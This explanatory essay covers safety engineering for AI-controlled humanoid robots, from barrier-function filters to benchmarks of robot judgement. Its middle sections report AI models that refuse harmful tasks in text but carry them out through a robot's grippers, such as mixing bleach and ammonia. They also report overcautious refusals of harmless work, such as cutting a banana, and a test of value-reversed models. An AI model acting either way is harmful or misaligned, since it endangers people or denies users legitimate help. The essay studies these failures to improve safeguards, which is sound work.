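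In the traditional design, the fallback controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. This suits a test flight better than a household robot, which would stop working for the day after its first mistake. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a way to return control to the neural network and used its mistakes to retrain it.

It can also be hard to prove in advance that a fallback controller works from every state in which it might take over. The alternative is to check during operation. The computer repeatedly computes a safe escape route from the robot's current state and stores the latest one, which the robot can follow if the computer can't find a new one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that run-time checks can keep a system safe without any information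 about how either controller works internally. In one case study, neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands while steering groups of simulated F-16s, but the aircraft did not collide.

### Safety filters and control barrier functions

Switching takes the whole task away from the main controller, even if only one part of a command was dangerous. A *safety filter* checks each command and can change it by just as much as safety requires. (*Safety with Agency* (2025) uses the term more broadly and counts switching as one type of filter.)

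Many filters use a *control barrier function*. This is a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The smaller the remaining margin, the more slowly the robot may use it up.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. Then h is the distance between them minus 0.5 metres, so at a distance of 0.6 metres, h is 0.1 metres. If α is 2 per second, h may shrink by at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 metres per second, so the robot may approach the person no faster than that.

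| Distance to the person | h | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 m | −0.1 m | must back away at 0.2 m/s |

A robot that always moves at the highest permitted speed halves its margin every 0.35 seconds but never uses it up. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) proves more generally that a system that starts in the safe set and obeys such a condition stays in that set. A smaller α makes the robot slow down earlier and more gently.

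If the person 0.6 metres away starts walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the same rule requires the robot to retreat at 1.4 metres per second, which it can't do if there is a wall behind it.

The filter picks the command closest to the main controller's proposal that still satisfies the rule. If the controller proposes, at 0.6 metres, to move forward at 0.5 metres per second and sideways at 0.3, the filter cuts the forward speed to 0.2 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The robot can then move around the person, whereas an emergency stop would have halted it.

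The main controller can also be a human. In 2024, the US Air Force Test Pilot School used barrier functions on its X-62A test aircraft to keep pilots within set boundaries, altitudes and g-forces, according to Electronic Design's *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (2025). The head of the company that supplied the software wrote the article.

### Adding the braking distance

The table applies to a robot that can change its speed instantly. Suppose instead that the robot can lose only 1 metre per second of speed each second. At 1.5 metres from the person, the rule allows it to travel at 2 metres per second. It needs 2 metres to stop from that speed, so it hits the person at 1 metre per second, even though it followed the rule until doing so required harder braking than its motors could deliver.

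The remedy is to subtract the braking distance from the margin:

h = d − 0.5 − v² / 2b

where d is the distance in metres, v the approach speed and b the strongest braking the robot can manage. With b at 1 metre per second squared, h is now −1 at 1.5 metres and 2 metres per second, so the robot should never have been going that fast. The highest safe speed at that distance is 1.4 metres per second. If the robot reaches h = 0, the rule requires full braking, and the robot stops exactly 0.5 metres from the person. A real design also subtracts the distance that the robot covers before its brakes respond.

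*Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (Chen, Sun and Liu, 2025) describes the general form of this problem. When the motors control acceleration and the margin depends only on position, the current command doesn't affect how fast the margin changes, so the rule can't separate safe commands from unsafe ones. Designers must therefore build speed into h. It is often unclear how to do this for a complicated robot with limited motors, and *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls it "notoriously challenging" to verify that a proposed h is a barrier function.

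### Reachability analysis

According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the underlying difficulty is that an action can break no rule now but lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable. *Reachability analysis* calculates which states these are, so the designer does not have to guess a formula.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents reachability analysis as a game between two players. One player controls the robot and tries to avoid a set of failure states, such as collisions. The other controls disturbances, such as wind or another vehicle, and tries to cause a failure. The computer works backwards from the failure states to find every state from which the second player can force a failure, whatever the first player does. From all other states, the robot can still avoid failure.

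Leaving out disturbances, the calculation gives each state s a value

V(s) = the smaller of h(s) and the best V that the robot can reach in its next step.

V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it always acts as safely as it can. The computer can start with V equal to h everywhere and repeat the update until the values stop changing. If h is again the plain distance margin, the robot at 1.5 metres and 2 metres per second has an h of 1 metre, but its V is negative because no command can keep it out of the forbidden zone. In this simple case, the calculation reproduces the braking-distance formula.

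The standard method stores V on a grid. The braking robot has two variables, distance and speed, so a grid with 100 values of each has 10,000 points. Every further variable multiplies that by 100. The Unitree G1, the humanoid in most of the studies below, has 29 joints in its usual version. An angle and a speed for each joint make 58 variables, so the grid would have 10¹¹⁶ points, far too many to store. Bansal and colleagues describe ways of splitting a problem into small parts, which gave exact answers for drone models with 6 and 10 variables. The problem is harder to split for a humanoid, because moving almost any joint affects its balance.

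### Learned approximations on real humanoids

Engineers can train a neural network to estimate V from examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *λ-Reachability* for a simulated G1 with 37 joints. Earlier methods corrected the estimate for each state by looking only one step ahead, so a fall affected the estimates for much earlier states very slowly during training. The new method looks ahead by a random number of steps, about 100 on average, and learns from the worst moment in those steps.

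In simulated tests with flying balls, the one-step method missed 60% of the states that later led to a violation, while the new method missed 6%. When the team threw balls at a real G1 and tracked them with a motion-capture system, the new method missed 31%. A network trained directly on the outcomes of complete simulated runs, which the team used as an ideal for comparison, still missed 23% on the real robot, so much of the loss came from the difference between simulation and reality. Like the safe-stoppability monitor, the new method only gives warnings, and another controller has to act on them.

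Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, built a filter that can override a humanoid robot's walking commands. It leaves the joints to the robot's own walking software and checks only the commanded forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. One neural network uses camera images, lidar or both to estimate how safe a proposed command is. If the estimate is too low, a second network supplies a safer command. Li tested the filter on a G1 robot in ten layouts with a bin on or near its path, before and after further training on 157 recorded walks.

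| Sensors the filter used | Runs with a collision, simulation | Real robot, before further training | Real robot, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Camera | 30% | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Lidar | 20% | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Both | 18% | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The filter helped, and the choice of sensor made a large difference. The simulated layouts were easier, since some had no bin. But with one collision in ten runs, the true collision rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The obstacle stood still, and the robot averaged only about a quarter of a metre per second. Li had defined any distance under 1 metre from an obstacle as unsafe, yet with both sensors the robot's closest approach to the bin's centre averaged 0.68 metres. An exact filter with correct information would have kept the robot at least 1 metre away whenever it started beyond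 that distance.

Both systems give up the mathematical guarantee, because a network that is accurate on its training examples may be wrong elsewhere. They also lose much of the simplicity that made the second component easier to trust than the first. Li's filter, for example, contains a large vision network of its own.

### Too many limits at once

A filter with exact formulas can fail in another way, because a humanoid has many body parts that could hit many things. Chen, Sun and Liu model the G1's body as 19 spheres. Ten obstacles nearby give 190 pairs to keep apart, and 29 pairs of body parts could hit each other, which makes 219 limits. The filter has to find a command that satisfies all of those in force at a given moment, and sometimes there is none. They distinguish three reasons:

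- Harm may be physically unavoidable, as when something moves towards a robot that has no room to retreat.
- The limits may contradict each other although a safe movement exists. If a wrist is between two shelves and too close to both, one limit requires it to move up and the other down. It could safely slide out sideways, but that satisfies neither.
- The arm may be unable to move as fast as a limit requires in its present posture.

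Chen, Sun and Liu handle such conflicts with a filter that first calculates the smallest overall relaxation of the limits that makes some command possible, then picks the permitted command closest to the operator's. For the wrist between the shelves, the conflicting requirements cancel out, so it stays at the same height but can still slide out. On a real G1, an operator wearing a headset steered both arms inside a narrow cabinet and deliberately took risks, and the filter prevented collisions despite several kinds of improper command. But the researchers concede that once the filter relaxes a limit, they can't bound the violation or guarantee safety.

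Crowding makes conflicts more likely. Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, counted the time steps that a simulated G1 spent in collision. With a barrier-function filter, there were none among 5 obstacles, 35 among 15, and 106 among 30. With a filter that pushes the robot away from obstacles, the counts were 0, 258 and 646. Some runs repeatedly returned "No Solution". The study covers one benchmark task, so the exact figures mean little for other robots, but passing a test with few obstacles does not show that a filter can cope with many.

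A filter also needs a rule for situations where every option is bad. In Chen, Sun and Liu's experiments, the plain version of the filter let the original dangerous command through whenever it found no solution. The filter in *FAITH* (2026) instead prioritizes actions with less predicted harm.

### What a better main controller changes

A guarantee from a barrier function or reachability analysis depends on correct sensing, a correct model of how the robot moves, enough braking power, and a complete list of limits, but not on the quality of the main controller. Mehmood and colleagues treat that controller as a black box in their proof. A filter that blocks every command that would drive an arm into a person does so whether the commands come from an excellent AI model or a random number generator.

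If the robot's body, surroundings and jobs stay the same, a better main controller needs no stronger filter against the hazards on the list. It may even manage with a weaker one, because it makes fewer mistakes for the filter to catch. This is a serious objection to the claim that more capable robots need stronger safeguards. Suppose a filter fails once in 1,000 interventions. It would fail every ten days with a clumsy controller that needs 100 interventions a day, but about once in 19 years with a controller that needs one a week. In Li's tests, the filter with both sensors overrode almost a third of the commands, largely because the main controller steered the robot straight towards its goal without accounting for the bin.

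In practice, a robot's surroundings and jobs rarely stay the same as it improves, because owners give a better robot more to do. This makes the four conditions harder to meet, some more than others.

*Braking power* depends on the motors, the brakes and the floor, so better software does not change it, but heavier loads reduce it. If a load halves the robot's braking power, its stopping distance doubles, and a filter that still uses the old value of b will start braking too late.

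The filter can tolerate small errors in its model of the robot. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances the system stays within a set of states somewhat larger than the intended one. In the example with α at 2 per second, a robot that always moves towards the person 0.1 metres per second faster than its filter commands would end up 0.45 metres away instead of 0.5, a difference the designer can allow for. In a simulation reported in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a filter of this kind kept a humanoid's hand from hitting its torso and its feet from hitting each other, despite an inaccurate model.

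Learned estimates are more fragile because improving the main controller can make them wrong. The network in *λ-Reachability*, for example, predicts what will happen under one particular controller. If the manufacturer replaces that controller with a better one, engineers have to train and test the network again.

*Sensing* gets harder as the robot enters more varied places. If the sensors overestimate every distance by 10 centimetres, the robot in the example stops 0.4 metres from the person when its filter measures 0.5. Several humanoid filters have avoided this problem in the laboratory. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) notes that one used the operator's headset to locate obstacles and another assumed that their positions were known. The paper's own filter uses a camera on the robot. A filter could also use the main controller's vision model, which would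 improve as the controller did. But a single error in that model could then affect both, much as a common cause can disable two stop circuits.

The list of limits is the part of a filter that weakens most as robots become more capable. Filters have the same gap as performance levels, because an expert first has to specify what counts as failure, as *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) explains. Designers can keep adding limits, but a robot that takes on new jobs from spoken instructions will keep meeting objects nobody listed, and some limits cannot be written as distances and speeds.

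## Teaching robots to recognise harmful actions

Suppose a toddler asks a household humanoid for the bread knife, and the robot slowly brings it over and holds it out, handle first. Speed and force limits wouldn't prevent this, because the robot moves slowly and barely touches the child. A safety filter that keeps the arm half a metre from people would block the handover, but it would also stop the robot from passing the child a cup. Any injury would come after the robot has let go, when its distance, speed and force are all within their limits.

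*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) calls protection against such hazards *semantic safety*, because it depends on what objects are and what people do with them. Its examples include handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater. Safety filters work from positions and speeds, which aren't enough to define these hazards because they don't show that people eat blueberries or that heaters get hot.

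The harm may also come much later than the action. If a robot puts a blanket on a heater, the blanket might catch fire an hour after the robot has left the room, when an emergency stop would no longer help.

A designer who tried to list the dangerous combinations of objects in a kitchen with 200 kinds of object would have to consider 19,900 possible pairs. Most are harmless, but some are dangerous, such as plastic on a hot stove or bleach mixed with ammonia. The list would also have to cover who is in the room and what the robot is doing. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle, where the tilt and flow are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

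### Asimov's three laws

The best-known attempt to give robots rules about harm is the set of three laws in Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround* (1942). Under the first law, a robot must not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. Under the second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. Under the third, it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the other two.

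Asimov's laws of robotics already fail in his story "Runaround". A robot on Mercury is ordered to fetch fuel from a pool that is dangerous to it. Its duties to obey and to protect itself balance out, so it circles the pool until a human walks into danger and the first law requires the robot to save him. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) adds the case of a robot surgeon that refuses to perform a life-saving operation because cutting the patient would be an injury.

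Engineers need a specification they can test a robot against, but Asimov's laws don't define "harm". The clause against allowing harm through inaction has no limits. A robot that took it literally would have to stop folding laundry and intervene whenever somebody in the house smoked. The second law requires robots to obey people but doesn't specify whose order to follow when two people disagree. Roboticists raised a more basic objection in 2009, which Sermanet and colleagues quote: the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?"

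Because foundation models accept instructions in English, they have removed that last obstacle, but not the others. A model instructed "do not harm" still depends on its training for what counts as harm.

### Rules made from pictures of accidents

Engineers now write *constitutions* for such robots. A constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that they put in front of every request to the model. Asimov started from general principles, but Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, started from particular situations and had AI models write the rules:

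1. They take an ordinary photograph of a home or office, recorded by a robot or by a person wearing a camera.
2. A model suggests a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator draws it.
3. The model invents several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. Grasping the chainsaw to cut a table leg suits a demolition robot but not a butler clearing the table.
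4. For the bad instructions it writes rules, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
5. A program merges the rules, leaving out any that repeat or contradict earlier ones.
6. In some versions, a model then looks for a case in which a rule gives the wrong answer and amends the rule to cover it. It can repeat this many times.

People are supposed to review the result before a robot uses it. Hospitals and factories might need different rules, since requiring robots to freeze when someone approaches can work in a factory but often can't in a hospital.

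The same process produced the questions for a test, the *ASIMOV benchmark*. One part pairs pictures with instructions, some of which can't be judged without the picture. For example, "place finger under this" may be harmless or dangerous depending on what "this" is. Another part uses reports from about 100 American hospital emergency departments, rewritten as situations such as slicing carrots on a mandoline without the guard. A third contains dilemmas, including some from science fiction. The model judges whether an instruction is undesirable, or whether it violates the constitution. Its score is the share of answers that match people's, so guessing gets about 50%.

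In a second mode, the researchers told the model to reverse its sense of good and bad but keep following its constitution. This imitates a model whose values are corrupted, and tests how much protection the written rules provide by themselves. All results below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Normal | Reversed values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
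| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3%, is 26 points above the score without rules, but nearly all the gain comes from the reversed mode. In normal use the rules added about 4 points. Some of that may come from the wording of the question, since a model without a constitution had to judge what was "undesirable", which is vaguer than whether an instruction breaks a rule. On the hospital cases, Asimov's laws scored slightly lower than no rules (87.6% against 89.7%), and six generated rules scored higher (94.7%). That part of the test had only 163 human answers for comparison, so small differences are weak evidence.

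Specific rules are more reliable than broad ones like "do what's best for humanity" when the model's own values are bad, because a robot can follow a rule against leaving a fenced area without judging what is good. But the best constitution is about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. Few owners would check it, and a robot that had to process it before each action would be slow.

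In a live trial, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution required it to protect fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because it considered the egg a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues count the banana as a failure of common sense and the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. They conclude that no constitution can be perfect and that the model has to use common sense to fill the gaps.

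### Google DeepMind's newer tests and models

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version of the benchmark, which separates recognising a danger from dealing with it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. Judging an action's effect was harder, with a top score of 74%. Claude's accuracy at recognising risks was 27% lower on video than on text, and GPT-5's was 40% lower.

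The models did worst on tasks that required them to stay within a robot's physical limits. In one task, the model is given a picture and a lifting limit of 20 kilograms, and must point to the objects the robot may pick up. Across such tasks, models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on the robot itself, generally scored lower than large ones. Letting a model reason for longer improved its answers, but a robot may not have time for this before it does something harmful, such as tipping over a kettle.

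These results are more than a year old, and Google DeepMind has since released newer robot models. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes two that work together. Gemini Robotics ER 2 interprets the scene, talks to people and plans, then calls on a *vision-language-action model*, which turns pictures and instructions into movements. The newest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the planner refuses to call for unsafe movements, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the benchmark also tests decisions on whether to stop or continue.

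Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. It halted a humanoid robot when somebody came close and resumed once the area was clear. This is clear progress, but timing remains a weakness. The model was off by an average of 0.96 seconds when it had to find the moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.5 metres in that time.

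Google DeepMind doesn't offer Gemini Robotics ER 2 as a safety device. The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which covers an earlier model, calls that model's ability to stop for people "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes how the model's judgement works alongside lower-level systems, such as collision avoidance.

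### Models that refuse in text but act on a robot

A model can recognise that an action is dangerous and still carry it out. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on five harmful tasks, first in text and then while the models controlled a two-armed robot. One task was to put "the can", which held compressed air, on a burner. Another was to put a "black brick", really a lithium power bank, into a pot of water. A third was to stab whatever wasn't the bread, and the other object was a baby doll.

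| What the model had to do | Refused |
|---|---|
| Give a user instructions in text | 73% |
| Describe its plan in text, as the robot's controller | 84% |
| Write a program for the simulated robot | 25% |
| Move the simulated grippers, using camera images | 19% |
| The same, with a list naming the objects | 18% |

On the real robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials when they controlled the grippers this way. GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of its trials on the real robot, although it had refused every request in text. Three of the models also controlled the robot by setting its joint angles, and they refused 41% of those trials.

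Some of this happened because the models misidentified objects. Two described the doll as a white bag or a bag of pink food. The list of objects should have prevented such errors, but it made no difference overall. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to pour them together in 18 of the 21. In the 174 runs where a model went ahead with the can and the burner, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models raise these hazards when asked in text.

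The doll is a weaker case, because stabbing a doll injures nobody. Half of the refusals that came before the robot moved were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. Models also differ a good deal on this task. *Inspect Robots* (2026), which used four of the same tasks, found that four of six models refused to mutilate the human-shaped object in most trials. Each task had only one wording, so the exact percentages could change with different instructions, but the drop in refusals from text to action is probably too large for wording to explain. Sun, Leet and colleagues suspect that models would refuse even less often outside a test, because models that recognise a test tend to refuse more.

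*Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, from King's College London, reports that every model tested approved at least one command that could do serious harm. Barez and American colleagues found that text prompts alone can lead AI-run robots to accept dangerous tasks they had refused when asked directly.

A high score on written questions is therefore poor evidence that a robot will act safely, but it does suggest that a second model could help by checking each command in text before the robot moves. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" to do this, and tested the check on seven driving situations in which the main model had already issued a dangerous command. Without a constitution or special prompting, the checker caught five of the seven, and with some constitutions it caught all seven. This result is promising but preliminary,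 because even a checker that missed one such command in ten would have about an even chance of catching all seven.

The checker must also identify the objects involved, and some dangers appear only in how the robot carries out an instruction. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) points out that a filter can reject an order to pour bleach onto an electronic device without any information about the robot. The danger in "Pass me the scissors", however, depends on which end the robot holds out.

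### Should protection depend on the model?

In *Beyond alignment* (2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford conclude that AI-run robots need several layers of safeguards that take context into account. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) lists three such safeguards: explicit written rules, checks at several stages between the instruction and the movement, and training data that teaches models which actions are unsafe.

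Barez, the paper's Oxford author, goes further in an opinion piece and calls for "safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical brake that stops the robot when its AI fails. He reasons that a broken skull can't be corrected the way a chatbot's wrong answer can, and that nobody can predict what a model will do with every unfamiliar object in a kitchen. The refusal experiments support him, because if a model's knowledge of a danger can disappear when it starts moving an arm, a designer can't rely on that knowledge to keep the arm away from someone's face.

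The layers Barez proposes deal with force and distance. They would stop a robot from hitting a child but would not address hazards such as a can on a burner or a blanket on a heater. The only safeguards against those are a person who notices, an owner who keeps dangerous things out of reach, or a model that can recognise the danger.

Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) raise a different problem in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*: making a model more cautious can also make it less useful. They asked three models to plan the forces for helpful tasks, such as massaging a neck or setting a dislocated wrist, and for harmful ones, such as breaking a wrist. They then repeated the requests after adding Asimov's first law to the prompt, with an instruction to stop if the model might be breaking that law. In a second experiment, the models had to choose how hard to grip a person's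 wrist or neck.

| Share of requests that produced a force | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Planned forces, harmful tasks | 53% | 19% |
| Planned forces, helpful tasks | 50% | 39% |
| Grip, harmful tasks | 67% | 1.7% |
| Grip, helpful tasks | 91% | 45% |

In the first experiment, the safeguard removed about two-thirds of the harmful plans and a fifth of the helpful ones. In the second, it removed nearly all of the harmful grips, but also half of the helpful ones. Xie and colleagues argue that to do work such as caring for old people at night, robots must learn to distinguish helpful actions from harmful ones that closely resemble them, and must sometimes take a harmful action by mistake. They don't conclude that developers should drop safeguards.

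The loss is real, but the experiment shows only that the models declined more often, not that their physical reasoning got worse. The researchers counted any force above a threshold as a helpful response and didn't test whether it would have set the wrist. The safeguard was also crude, because it required the model to stop at any possible injury, which is what keeps Asimov's robot surgeon from operating. The size of the loss varied between models, all of them now old. With the safeguard on, GPT-4.1 Mini still produced every helpful grip, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 73% to none. A better model or a better rule might avoid much of the loss.

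Because dangerous requests are rare, a cautious checker can still block far more harmless actions than dangerous ones. Suppose a care robot makes 1,000 decisions a day, one of them dangerous, and a checker judges 90% of both kinds correctly. It would let a dangerous action through about once every ten days and block about 100 harmless ones every day. The staff would soon switch the checker off. Sending doubtful cases to a nurse would help only if there were few enough for the nurse to consider each one.

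This objection applies mainly to safeguards that work through the model's judgement. A brake or a force limit acts after the model has chosen an action, so it doesn't interfere with the model's reasoning. It is better to keep those limits independent and let the model's judgement add restrictions but never relax them. Then, if the model wrongly classifies an action as safe, the arm still can't hit anyone harder than the limits allow. Strict limits hinder most household jobs very little, since a robot can fold shirts and carry cups within them.

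Limits on a robot's force and its distance from people can rule out useful care work. Setting a dislocated wrist takes more force than a limit based on the onset of pain would allow, and a robot that washes or dresses a patient has to enter any zone meant to keep it away from them. For such tasks, a designer has to either approve a higher limit for that job, with someone present who can stop the robot, or leave the job to people.

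## Does greater capability require stronger safeguards?

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, a policy paper on AI-run robots, predict that the rapid growth of such robots' abilities and numbers will make the potential harms more severe. From there it is a short step to the claim that safeguards must grow stronger too. For accidents and misjudgements, the argument has four premises:

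1. More physical power makes each failure more harmful.
2. More tasks bring more hazards that nobody has listed.
3. Less supervision means that people catch fewer of the robot's errors.
4. More copies make rare faults frequent, and shared software can make them simultaneous.

Each premise is about a different kind of capability, so one may be true when another is false. Foresight, the fifth kind, matters mainly if a robot might resist its operators, which is a separate problem from accidents.

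### Physical power

The first premise follows from physics, since a heavier or faster robot hits harder, but even a strong robot can only hurt people within its reach.

A robot arm in a locked cage harms nobody, however strong it is, so a fence seems to keep greater power from causing more injury. A lightweight body also does this.

The fence is itself a safeguard and has to be stronger when the arm is stronger, so it is a poor counterexample to the claim that more capable robots need stronger safeguards. The gate interlock on the fenced arm needed performance level (PL) d on the risk graph. If the arm could only bruise people, the same gate with the same number of visitors would need only PL b. A light body makes a robot safer by removing its power, so the robot is no longer an example of greater physical capability.

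The premise therefore stands, but it doesn't imply that a strong robot needs better judgement. The extra strength can go into the fence.

### Hazards nobody listed

Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, grades robots by how they are controlled, from remote operation, through imitation of recorded demonstrations, to learning by trial and error. Kolhar, who tests humanoids at Figure AI but writes in a personal capacity, argues that each level adds a new type of failure. Engineers can work through a list of test situations for robots at the lower levels, but a robot at the top level can behave in too many ways for any list to cover.

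Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for the safety of AI-run robots, make a similar point about a kitchen with a child in it. They also explain that experience with driverless cars is of limited use for these robots, because a car is safe largely by avoiding contact, whereas most household and factory jobs require touching things.

However, a robot that can do more may also understand more. A robot that runs on a foundation model might notice that a heater is on, even if no designer thought of heaters, while a machine that only carries boxes cannot tell a heater from a shelf.

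Suppose every job brings the same number of unlisted hazards, so a robot that does 100 jobs meets ten times as many as one that does 10. If the narrower robot recognises none of them, the general one must recognise 90% to be equally safe. If the narrower robot recognises half, the general one must recognise 95%. These figures are probably too high, because jobs overlap and the hundredth adds fewer new hazards than the first. If 100 jobs brought only three times as many hazards as 10, the general robot could match a narrower one that recognises none by recognising two-thirds.

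In Google DeepMind's tests, some AI models recognised about 90% of dangers described in writing, but newer models refused only about a fifth of harmful tasks when they controlled a robot's grippers. The comparison is rough, because refusing a harmful order isn't the same as noticing a hazard that nobody mentioned. Still, the second premise looks sound for today's robots, though it could become false if models get better at acting on the dangers they recognise.

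A robot that becomes able to spot unlisted hazards would have a stronger safeguard than before, although the safeguard would be part of the same model that chooses the robot's actions.

### Errors that people no longer catch

If a supervisor catches a share c of a robot's dangerous errors in time, removing the supervisor multiplies the number that get through by 1 / (1 − c). That number rises tenfold if the supervisor was catching nine in ten errors, doubles if they were catching half, and rises by about 5% if they were catching one in twenty.

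So the third premise depends on how effective the supervisor was. A supervisor with a stop button nearly always reacts too late when a fast arm is close to somebody, so removing the supervisor barely reduces safety in that case.

For slow errors, c can be high because a person has minutes to notice that a robot has put a blanket on a heater or is sorting the wrong pills into a box. The loss of supervision matters for this kind of error, and stop circuits do little about it.

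Driverless taxis fit this pattern. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs its cars without drivers, but the software can still request help from remote staff in unusual situations. Waymo says this arrangement has helped it expand safely. It works only if the software detects when it needs help, so Kolhar wants engineers to test separately whether a robot can detect gaps in its own knowledge.

The premise that more capable robots need stronger safeguards holds in a narrower form. A robot that works without supervision needs automatic safeguards to replace the interventions people could have made. Removing supervision doesn't change what is needed for hazards that people were always too slow to stop, because automatic safeguards already had to handle those alone.

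### One million robots

Kolhar points out that anyone can buy a humanoid for $14,000, so large fleets are plausible. Suppose a manufacturer has one million robots in use, each working 2,000 hours a year, for a total of 2 billion hours. Suppose also that each robot's protective stop has one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, the boundary between PL d and PL e. A single robot would have such a failure once every 5,000 years on average, while the fleet would have 200 a year, or about one every 44 hours.

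Most of these failures need not injure anyone. An injury happens only if someone steps into the robot's path before anyone discovers the fault, and the robot's other safeguards also fail.

Suppose a person steps into each robot's path once every 100 working hours, and a separate force limit prevents injury nine times out of ten. The number of injuries then depends on how often the robot tests its stop. If it tests the stop after every eight-hour shift, a fault stays hidden for four hours on average. The chance that someone needs the stop in that time is about 4%, so this would happen in about 8 of the 200 failures.

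| How often the robot tests its stop | Failures in which someone needs the stop first | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every 8 working hours | 8 | 0.8 |
| Every 40 working hours | 35 | 3.5 |
| Every 2,000 working hours | 190 | 19 |

Frequent testing reduces the injuries by a factor of 24 without making the hardware any more reliable.

It is less clear that a large fleet needs stronger safeguards than a small one. A household faces the same risk from its robot whether the manufacturer has sold ten or a million. A household that accepts one failure in 5,000 years has no reason to demand a safer robot just because strangers have bought the same model.

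A regulator might instead consider the total number of failures. If a country tolerated only two such failures a year, 10,000 robots could meet that limit with one failure per 10 million hours, but a million robots would need one per billion hours. Even the Siemens emergency-stop chain described earlier, with 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, would fail about 15 times a year across a million robots.

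The household's view seems more reasonable for faults that affect one robot at a time, because the total work the robots do grows along with the injuries. Waymo likewise asks people to judge it by crashes per mile, since a growing fleet can have more crashes even as each car gets safer.

### The same fault in every robot

Shared software can disable the stop in many robots at once. Suppose the stop never fails at random, but once in 5,000 years a bad update disables it in all one million robots. The average is still 200 failures a year. If the failures were random, there would be between 170 and 230 in about 19 years out of 20. With the bad update, there would be none in nearly every year, but a million on the day it happened.

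In the first eight-hour shift after that update, robots would fail to stop about 80,000 times when someone stepped into their path. If the force limits still worked, about 8,000 of those failures would injure someone. If the update had also disabled the force limits, the number of injuries could be far higher.

A connected fleet also has advantages. A fault too rare for one owner ever to see appears somewhere in the fleet within days, and the manufacturer can send the repair to every robot overnight. It can also send each update to 1% of the robots first. In the example, that would limit the first shift's injuries to about 80, if somebody noticed the problem and halted the rollout. A large fleet therefore needs stronger safeguards mainly in how the manufacturer tests and releases software.

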